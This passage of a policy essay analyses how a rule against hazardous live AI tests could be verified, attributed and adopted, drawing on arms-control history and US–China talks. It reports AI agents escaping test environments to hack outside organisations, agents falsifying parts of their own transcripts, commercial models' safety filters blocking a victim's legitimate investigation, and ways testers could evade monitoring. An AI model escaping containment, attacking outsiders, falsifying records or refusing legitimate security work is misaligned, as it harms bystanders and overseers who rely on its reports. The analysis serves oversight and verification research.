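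They found this trade-off in three different settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no weapons programme to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

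Coe and Vaynman also express the problem mathematically. One state may cheat in secret, and the other has only its own intelligence to rely on. A deal without inspections can hold only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that one round of cheating succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not succeeded. *S* is the two states' combined savings from having a deal, *G* is how much more the cheater gets if it succeeds than if the deal collapses, and *k* is the cost of cheating. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because future benefits count for a little less than present ones. The left side is the largest reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

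For a hazardous AI test, *k* is close to zero, because leaving a connection open takes almost no resources. If *k* is exactly zero and rivals have no chance of detecting a failed attempt, the condition reduces to *S* ≥ *G*, so the deal survives only if it is worth at least as much to the two sides together as successful cheating is to one of them. If *G* were twice *S*, and cheating succeeded one time in five, rivals would need at least a 25% chance of detecting a failed attempt.

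This is a little encouraging, because sealed tests can provide most of the information that live ones do, which keeps *G* small. But in the model, everyone learns of successful cheating immediately, as they might when a state reveals a new weapon. A laboratory could learn something useful from a secret live test and never reveal it. The deal would then depend much more on detection than it does in the formula.

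### Technologies that look alike

Some weapons are easier to monitor than others. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is easy to recognize. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who examines it may also learn commercial secrets.

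AI evaluations are closer to the fermenter, because an agent attacking a simulated company uses the same chips and much of the same software as one fixing a customer's code. The draft's criteria are therefore whether the environment was sealed and whether the tester was watching. An inspector can judge both without knowing the test's purpose.

Rules about effects also have the drawback that a state can discover a violation only after the harm has happened, for example after an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers. Under a rule about possession, a state that finds a banned missile in a silo can respond before anyone fires it.

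### How much checking is enough?

No monitoring system catches everything, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) found that this decision was political. Governments agreed on verification when the important people on each side wanted a deal and believed that workable checks would not cost too much. People who opposed a deal made the technical difficulties worse to block it. Gallagher also blamed the superpowers' adversarial approach, which encouraged each side to seek an advantage by cheating or spying, and recommended more joint decisions about verification.

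Daley's example is muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on the rock, the construction work and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that all of these would favour the cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Neither side's conclusion followed from the physics alone. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The politics of verification* that technical arguments were misused again in the 1980s talks on verifying the yield limit, although those talks also produced better procedures and changed attitudes about whether the Soviet Union had complied.

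Other specialists agree that there is no neutral standard for how much verification is enough. A study published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concludes that negotiators have to settle this for each agreement, and warns that states tend to read evidence in ways that confirm what they already believe. The Stimson Center points out that judgements depend on what people assume about the other side's motives, the value of cheating and the possible responses. Gleason (2024) finds that verification has often been blamed for failed talks on space weapons when political and strategic disputes mattered more.

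The bias can also favour an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government has often been reluctant to confront violations because it wanted to protect the arms-control process, and kept observing agreements long after its opponents had stopped. On this view, better detection achieves little if governments ignore the violations it reveals.

The draft rule exists to protect outsiders, so its adequacy would be better measured by how often and how soon inspectors or victims discover actual harm than by whether they detect every test. The dispute would probably be over small secret tests, since a laboratory can run an agent on a few rented machines without anyone knowing. An opponent could conclude that the whole rule is unverifiable, but a secret test that affects no outsiders does little to defeat the rule's purpose.

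### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley's main argument, published in August 2026, is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the deal use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because it can extract more from the same data. For example, a series of simple compliance reports, combined with satellite images and records of electricity use, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. States also have to consider what a rival could later infer from stored data with better tools.

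Daley developed this argument for training runs. In Daley's example, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation and to let each other monitor it. Such a run needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can look for.

A hazardous test may be much smaller than a training run. It can run on a few of the chips that serve a company's customers, so satellites and electricity meters would not detect it. Inspectors would have to rely on the tester's own records from the start, and transcripts of hacking tests are sensitive. If inspectors need transcripts, Daley's cycle applies to tests at least as strongly as to training.

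The concern about exposing secrets applies less strongly to checking whether a test was sealed. A sealed environment should exchange no traffic with the outside, so a device at its boundary could record whether any passed through. Inspectors would not have to see the model or what it was doing. They might learn when tests took place, which could hint at an approaching release, but that is much less sensitive than how the model works.

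This would come close to what Daley calls "filterability", where the inspected party can separate proof of compliance from everything else and check what the inspectors kept. Daley is cautious about how far the idea can go. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Test environments would be a sensible place to try the idea because the question is narrow.

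Daley also wants specialists to study possible ways of cheating before governments take fixed positions. They would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who funds them, publish the range of uncertainty and have others repeat the work, but keep the dangerous details private. For AI tests, the study could include staged violations like the one in the Nevada experiment. For example, inspectors from other institutes could try to find a harmless hidden connection. Such an exercise would give negotiators a measured detection rate.

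Timing matters more for tests than for training. Monitors can detect a training run while it is under way, before anyone has used the model. An agent being tested can harm an outsider within minutes, so international inspectors would nearly always arrive after the harm was done. They could deter carelessness and help the victims, but only the tester's own monitoring could stop the test in time.

### What could reveal a violation?

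**Reports by victims** are the most direct evidence, but the 2026 incidents show that they are uneven. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring connected several warning signs and identified the intrusion. Its AI agents then reconstructed what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours instead of days. By contrast, neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

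Three organisations are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the difference between them makes sense. Hugging Face is a technology company with a capable security team, and hundreds of agents attacked it over several days. Anthropic reports that Claude got into its targets by basic means, such as weak passwords. Organisations with weak defences are easier for a stray agent to enter and probably less likely to notice it, so victims' reports will tend to miss the organisations that most need protection.

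Some outsiders notice something wrong without knowing what they have found. In AISI's case, the maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it in an isolated environment. Neither could have known that it came from a government test. An agreed body that accepted reports of such incidents from anyone could compare them and contact the likely testers.

Victims may also need help to investigate. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security users, according to Mondaq's *Houdini, Meet AI Agents*. A notification rule could require developers to offer every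 victim similar access immediately, since a small company may be unable to run a large model itself.

**Network traffic** is better evidence about tests that an organisation has declared. Unusual traffic alerted AISI's security team. Any traffic into or out of a supposedly sealed environment is a violation or a fault, whatever it contains, so software can check every run. However, a boundary device can monitor only the environment it is attached to, so a laboratory that wanted to cheat would run the test somewhere else.

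**Computing records** can help inspectors find those other places. A cloud provider knows which customers rented machines and when, and a laboratory's own systems record which jobs used a model. An inspector could compare the number of jobs with the number of test records and ask about any difference. The records alone could not show whether a job was used to attack anyone, and they would help little with a small model run on privately owned hardware.

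**Whistleblowers** can reveal things that instruments would miss. OpenAI staff knew in May that agents had reached the internet, about two months before the public did. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would check its restrictions on AI research through interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations and a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. It would also allow monitoring of some researchers' jobs and whereabouts, which would be out of proportion for a rule about safe testing. The secure reporting system would be easier to adopt, and could also protect an employee who thought a run should stop. But whistleblowers can report only what they know, and in Irregular's tests nobody had noticed the open connection.

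**Inspection of test logs** can find such hidden accidents, as Anthropic's review did, but a small random sample would probably miss them. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, of which six were bad. An inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 45,000 for a 90% chance. Inspectors would therefore need software to search every run and people to read what it flagged.

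Complete logs may still be inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all on a small scale. Inspectors should therefore compare transcripts with network records that the agent did not produce. They would also have to check that no set of records was missing, because a missing set led Anthropic to overlook its January incident.

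A full investigation takes much longer than a search for violations. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators would need to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation first. For a rule like the draft, the narrower investigation would usually show whether the tester had checked its environment, watched the run and told the victim.

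### Whose test was it?

A victim that detects an intrusion may still not know who caused it. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out and thought they were built on software for security research, but it did not know which model they used. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face and OpenAI did not confirm the link to OpenAI until four days later, when they compared stolen credentials. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had also asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done in both companies' networks.

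Without OpenAI's cooperation, the attack might have looked like a crime or a foreign operation. Identifying the model would not have shown who was responsible, because the developer, a paying customer or someone with a stolen account could have been using it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so there may be no provider with records to consult. A hostile state could also imitate a known laboratory's test to embarrass it.

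Because hazardous tests are rare, an accusation that someone ran one is more likely to be wrong. Suppose investigators study 1,000 intrusions by AI agents, ten of which came from tests. Their method identifies nine of the ten, but also mistakes 5% of the other 990, or about 50 cases, for tests. Only about 15% of the accusations would be right. These figures are invented, but any method with a modest error rate will produce mostly false accusations if ordinary attacks greatly outnumber tests.

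A confidential matching system would be more reliable than guessing from an agent's style. A victim could report details to the agreed body, such as the addresses the intruder used and when it acted. Testers would then have to search their records for a match, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did informally. A match on several precise details would be strong evidence, but the lack of a match would prove little unless inspectors could confirm that the testers had searched.

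Even after a match, the tester might dispute what kind of event it was. A state that sent an agent into a rival's network to show off the agent's abilities could say it was gathering intelligence, which rule 1 does not cover. Extending the rule to every intrusion by an AI agent would close this gap, but it would also ban a form of espionage that states are unlikely to give up. A narrower change would apply the ban on self-spreading agents to anyone who releases one, whatever the purpose.

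A government could also claim the opposite, that a deliberate attack was an evaluation that had escaped. This excuse would be quite believable after 2026.

Records made before the test would help distinguish an accident from an attack. A tester could write down the test's scope and permitted systems, compute a short digital fingerprint of the document and deposit only the fingerprint with the agreed body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the test, but if the tester later produced the document, anyone could check that it had not changed. A state that claimed an accident but had deposited nothing would be admitting at least that it had run a dangerous agent without the required precautions. A careful attacker could deposit a false plan in advance, so the fingerprint would have to be weighed against the monitoring records and how quickly the state stopped the agent and warned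 the victim.

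## Should the limit be a norm or a treaty, and who would accept it?

A rule against hazardous tests could begin as a promise by AI companies, a pledge by one government, a declaration by several governments or a treaty. These options differ in how quickly they could take effect, whom they would bind and how easily a participant could leave.

### Four ways to adopt a rule

| Route | Speed | Who it covers | What a violator risks | How to leave |
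|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact among laboratories | Weeks or months | Companies that sign, and their evaluators if contracts require it | Lost reputation or contracts, and possibly a lawsuit | Announce it, or quietly change a policy |
| Pledge by one state | Possibly immediate | Government testers; companies only if the state also passes a law | Criticism from other governments | A later government can drop it |
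| Joint political declaration | Months or years | Government testers in every country that joins | Criticism from more governments | Lawful at any time, but embarrassing |
| Treaty | Usually years | Governments, which may have to regulate companies | Legal claims, and inspections or sanctions if the treaty provides for them | Formal notice, such as the three months in the 1963 nuclear treaty |

A pledge by one state would cover less in AI than it did in space. The United States could limit its anti-satellite tests with a promise because only governments had the missiles. A similar British promise about AI would apply to AISI, but an American one would not stop OpenAI from running a live evaluation unless Congress also passed a law. A compact among laboratories could cover most of the known testers but no armed forces.

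A treaty does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. The main advantage of a treaty on AI tests is that it could oblige governments to regulate companies and would be harder for a new president or prime minister to drop than a pledge. But American ratification would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

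Confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce mistrust between rivals, do not need that vote. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) notes that a government can also revoke them to protest against a rival's behaviour. Being able to withdraw makes the measures easier to accept, but they may disappear when tension is highest. They sometimes last, as when Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States after invading Ukraine.

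Starting with a promise doesn't have to rule out a treaty later. The United States and the Soviet Union observed a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests for 14 years before it became legally binding. But a weak promise could satisfy the public and reduce the pressure for a law.

### When is a pledge believed?

Anyone can promise not to run hazardous tests, so rivals need a reason to believe the promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that governments and AI companies consider "costly signals", which are statements or actions whose sender will pay a price for backing down. It describes four kinds, which could apply to hazardous tests as follows:

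- Tying hands: a laboratory publicly promises to keep its hacking agents offline, and would lose trust if it broke the promise.
- Sunk costs: it pays for a sealed cyber range at the start.
- Instalment costs: it keeps paying over time, for example by giving outside inspectors continuing access to its test records.
- Reducible costs: it pays at the start but can recover some of the money later, as with a monitoring system that makes future investigations cheaper.

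A laboratory that planned to cheat could also build a sealed range and use it for most of its tests. Spending money on a range therefore shows that a laboratory can comply with the limit, but is weaker evidence that it will. A public promise is better evidence if breaking it would seriously harm the laboratory and others would probably find out.

Suppose a dishonest laboratory would gain *V* by winning people's trust while secretly continuing its live tests, and would lose *L* if someone caught it. If *q* is the chance of that happening, a false promise does not pay when:

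*qL* > *V*

If *V* were $100 million and *L* were $500 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 20%. Outside access to test records raises that chance, which makes a public promise more convincing.

An honest laboratory might refuse to sign if it could also lose *L* over an accident. The penalty for an accident that a careful laboratory reports promptly should therefore be much smaller than the penalty for hiding one.

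Companies in California already risk a lawsuit over misleading assurances, as the state's case against OpenAI shows. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that included a testing pledge in its framework would also risk penalties under that law for breaking the pledge.

CSET adds that a commitment is more credible when government and company leaders do not contradict each other. If American laboratories promised restraint while the president dismissed the need for guardrails, Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that the promise would last.

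### What governments and companies have proposed

None of the main proposals now under discussion directly limits hazardous tests:

| Proposal | Does it limit hazardous tests? | Does it limit training or deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | No, though the two sides may exchange testing practices | No, apart from an unwritten understanding about military decisions |
| Manchester Compact | Not directly, though incident reports and outside checks could help | Possibly, through its principle of human control |
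| Amodei's proposals for a US law | Not directly; they would require more testing | Yes, the government could block risky training |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Not directly; it would require audits of models | Yes, above a computing threshold |
| Draft treaty to halt superintelligence | Only if the test is part of restricted training | Yes, both |

#### The US–China dialogue

In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to begin an official dialogue on AI. The previous one was two years earlier, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the immediate aim was a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Such a protocol would cover criminals, but not a careless test by a laboratory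 or a state.

Officials held the first talks in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and the White House said the next exchange would take place by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)).

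In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. This is the closest the dialogue has come to the subject of hazardous tests. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. As of early December, it was still unclear whether the channel was working.

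After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this means that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The agreement would do little to prevent a hazardous demonstration, because a state could have an officer approve the release of a hacking agent, or deny that the release was a major operation.

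#### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four principles: people must be able to notice when an AI system goes wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI must benefit the public.

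The principles on incidents and independent checks could easily cover hazardous tests, but Burnham has not yet published terms that would limit such tests. AISI is due to propose international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If those standards included requirements for test environments, laboratories could adopt them long before the 2027 summit. AISI would be an awkward source of such rules after its failure in July, but it also knows from experience what can go wrong.

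Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups set principles for each country to put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). One advantage of the G20 is that it includes the United States, China and India. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at its 2025 summit (The Telegraph (India)'s *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*).

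In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) found that 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 never described AI governance as a race or rivalry. Turobov takes this as a sign of real cooperation. But governments gave up little by using friendly language, and the G20's 2019 AI principles were non-binding.

Trump is the most obvious obstacle to the compact. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact may therefore have to be vague enough for the United States to accept, or go ahead without US participation.

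#### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for an American law in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, and wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

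An evaluator inside the laboratory could notice an unsafe test, even though the proposals mainly concern training. The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* describes an evaluator with continuing access while a model is in development, and checkpoints that apply once the model shows certain dangerous abilities. But the law would have to require the evaluator to check test environments, since someone looking for dangerous abilities might not ask whether the test itself is safe.

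#### Two treaties on training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which developers could train models above a computing threshold only with strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and governance. A network of government AI institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The model audits would probably lead to more dangerous-capability tests, and the governance audits could cover how a developer runs its tests.

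Choosing the threshold would be difficult. Scholefield and colleagues found earlier proposals for international limits that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models with less computation, so governments would have to revise the threshold regularly.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes much further. It would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A 15-member council could order an inspection by majority vote, so no single country would have a veto. The draft describes its text as an illustration and its numbers as guesses.

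The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, so it could stop a large training run in which agents practise hacking. But prompting a finished model is not training, so a laboratory could comply with the computing limits and still give an existing agent open internet access during an evaluation.

### What each side wants

The United States wants to keep its lead in AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the country is at least a year ahead and "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Yet the same week, Fox News reported him as saying that both leaders wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The American position is therefore unclear, but a rule that neither slowed training nor revealed how a model works would conflict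 with it less than most proposals would.

American officials also have a reason to keep talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn about the United States in the same way, which may limit how much either side reveals.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the US to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's technical guidance already warns that models may escape from test environments or deceive evaluators, but it is not binding. The country's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public, so they might not cover an internal research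 model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Each side tends to read the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent said Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026). If each government believes the other wants talks out of weakness, either may treat a request for a testing rule as a tactic.

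Middle powers have little control over the most advanced models, but a test that goes wrong could still harm them. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos Preview model mainly to American companies, leaving most governments without access. It argues that middle powers can either align with Washington or Beijing, or coordinate with each other. As a group they would have some influence, because AI companies want them as customers and want to avoid large disruptions. Before buying a company's services, they could ask it to promise to notify them promptly of accidents.

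The laboratories' interests are mixed. A laboratory that gives up live tests on its own may worry that a competitor will skip the precautions and release a model sooner. A compact would reduce that worry. But Chatham House reports that some companies lobbied against an earlier version of Trump's executive order, which had a longer period for tests before release.

Independent researchers need access to capable models, permission from the owners of the systems they test, and freedom to publish. A clear rule could protect them by letting them show that they had acted responsibly. It could also give a developer or government a new reason to exclude them.

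### Would a limit protect incumbents or silence critics?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A rule on hazardous tests could have this effect because a small nonprofit may need much of the same equipment and supervision as a large laboratory but have far less money to pay for them.

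Governments could reduce the burden of a limit by providing sealed ranges that approved outsiders can use. However, the American government is currently poorly equipped to do this. The Associated Press puts the annual budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's. A rule could also exempt tests with weak models, as long as those models could not reach other people's systems.

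Silencing researchers would be a more serious harm. A developer could refuse to let a critic test its model by claiming that the critic's environment was unsafe. Developers should therefore not be the only ones who decide whether an environment is safe enough. An independent body could approve it, and researchers could appeal if a developer still refused.

The rule should also not restrict publication. Researchers do not attack outsiders when they show officials a dangerous model in a closed room, as in the House demonstration, or when they report that a laboratory's test has escaped. A testing rule that also required permission to speak would be easy for governments and companies to abuse, although concerns about publishing dangerous details are real.

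### Objections to AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that treating it as a class of weapons is a "category error". The same model can draft a legal document, write a fraudulent email or help design a protein, and inspectors would find its owner holding the same model in each case.

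This is a strong argument against counting or banning dangerous models, but a weaker one against a rule that only requires tests to be sealed and supervised. The same difficulty arises when a laboratory says that an agent was doing ordinary work rather than taking a test, so the rule would have to cover internal use too.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it, and they cite German and Soviet violations of earlier agreements. They add that China is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. They propose instead to deny China advanced chips and other inputs while the United States moves as fast as possible.

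How much cheating matters depends on what the honest side gives up. A country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly training a much stronger model while its rival stopped, but it would gain much less by secretly running live evaluations while its rival kept to sealed tests. American laboratories have also already adopted many of the necessary precautions, so a rule would burden them less than it would have before July.

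The legal imbalance remains, since an American company that broke the rule could face a public lawsuit while a Chinese company might face no visible consequences. The United States could make some commitments conditional on China's behaviour, but it would have little reason to resume attacks on strangers' systems just because China had carried them out. Export controls need not prevent an agreement either. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

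Dodge and Hochberg's third objection is that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about its own weapons, while less scrupulous adversaries kept learning. This would be a strong objection to banning all dangerous-capability tests in AI. Scholefield and colleagues explain that evaluators still do not know how to make their tests fully reliable and comprehensive. A government therefore has good reason to want more testing. A state that stopped testing could release a dangerous model by mistake or fail to prepare for an attack.

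A ban limited to hazardous tests would leave a smaller gap in the evidence, mainly about how a model behaves toward unsuspecting strangers. That evidence could occasionally be important, so a government that accepts the rule should acknowledge the loss and fund better substitutes.

### Steps that do not require much trust

**Incident hotlines** are the most developed idea because Washington and Beijing have already agreed to create one. They resemble the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Governments controlled the weapons in that crisis, but a government may not know what an AI laboratory's agent has done. The hotline could be useless in the hours when a warning matters most unless laboratories have to report incidents to their government much sooner than California's 15-day deadline.

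The two governments could agree on examples of incidents that require a call, such as an agent entering the other country's power grid or copying itself across a border. They could then practise with mock alerts. A caller would also need a way to pass on technical details that help the victim stop the agent, without sharing the model itself.

Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host emergency channels if the United States and China stop talking. The channels might be particularly useful for smaller countries, which could otherwise depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on a warning.

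Advance notice could prevent a military exercise from looking like an attack. A state might announce the dates of a large test with hacking agents and name a contact who can answer questions if something goes wrong. Notice does not make a live attack acceptable, though, because people who have been told about a risk have not necessarily consented to it.

**Joint exercises** would let evaluators from different countries watch the same model in a controlled setting. Shoker and colleagues argue that governments could share the results of such tests while revealing less about how they built a model. They also think disclosing a known flaw could make a later explanation more believable. If a state had already warned that its agent sometimes left its test range, rivals would have more reason to accept that an intrusion was accidental. But a state could also disclose a flaw to prepare an excuse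 for a deliberate attack, so it would need to provide evidence that it was fixing the problem.

American and Chinese teams could run an older or openly available model on a test range with a harmless hidden fault, then compare how quickly they noticed the fault, stopped the agent and used the hotline. Each side would learn whether the other was able to keep a promise to contain its tests.
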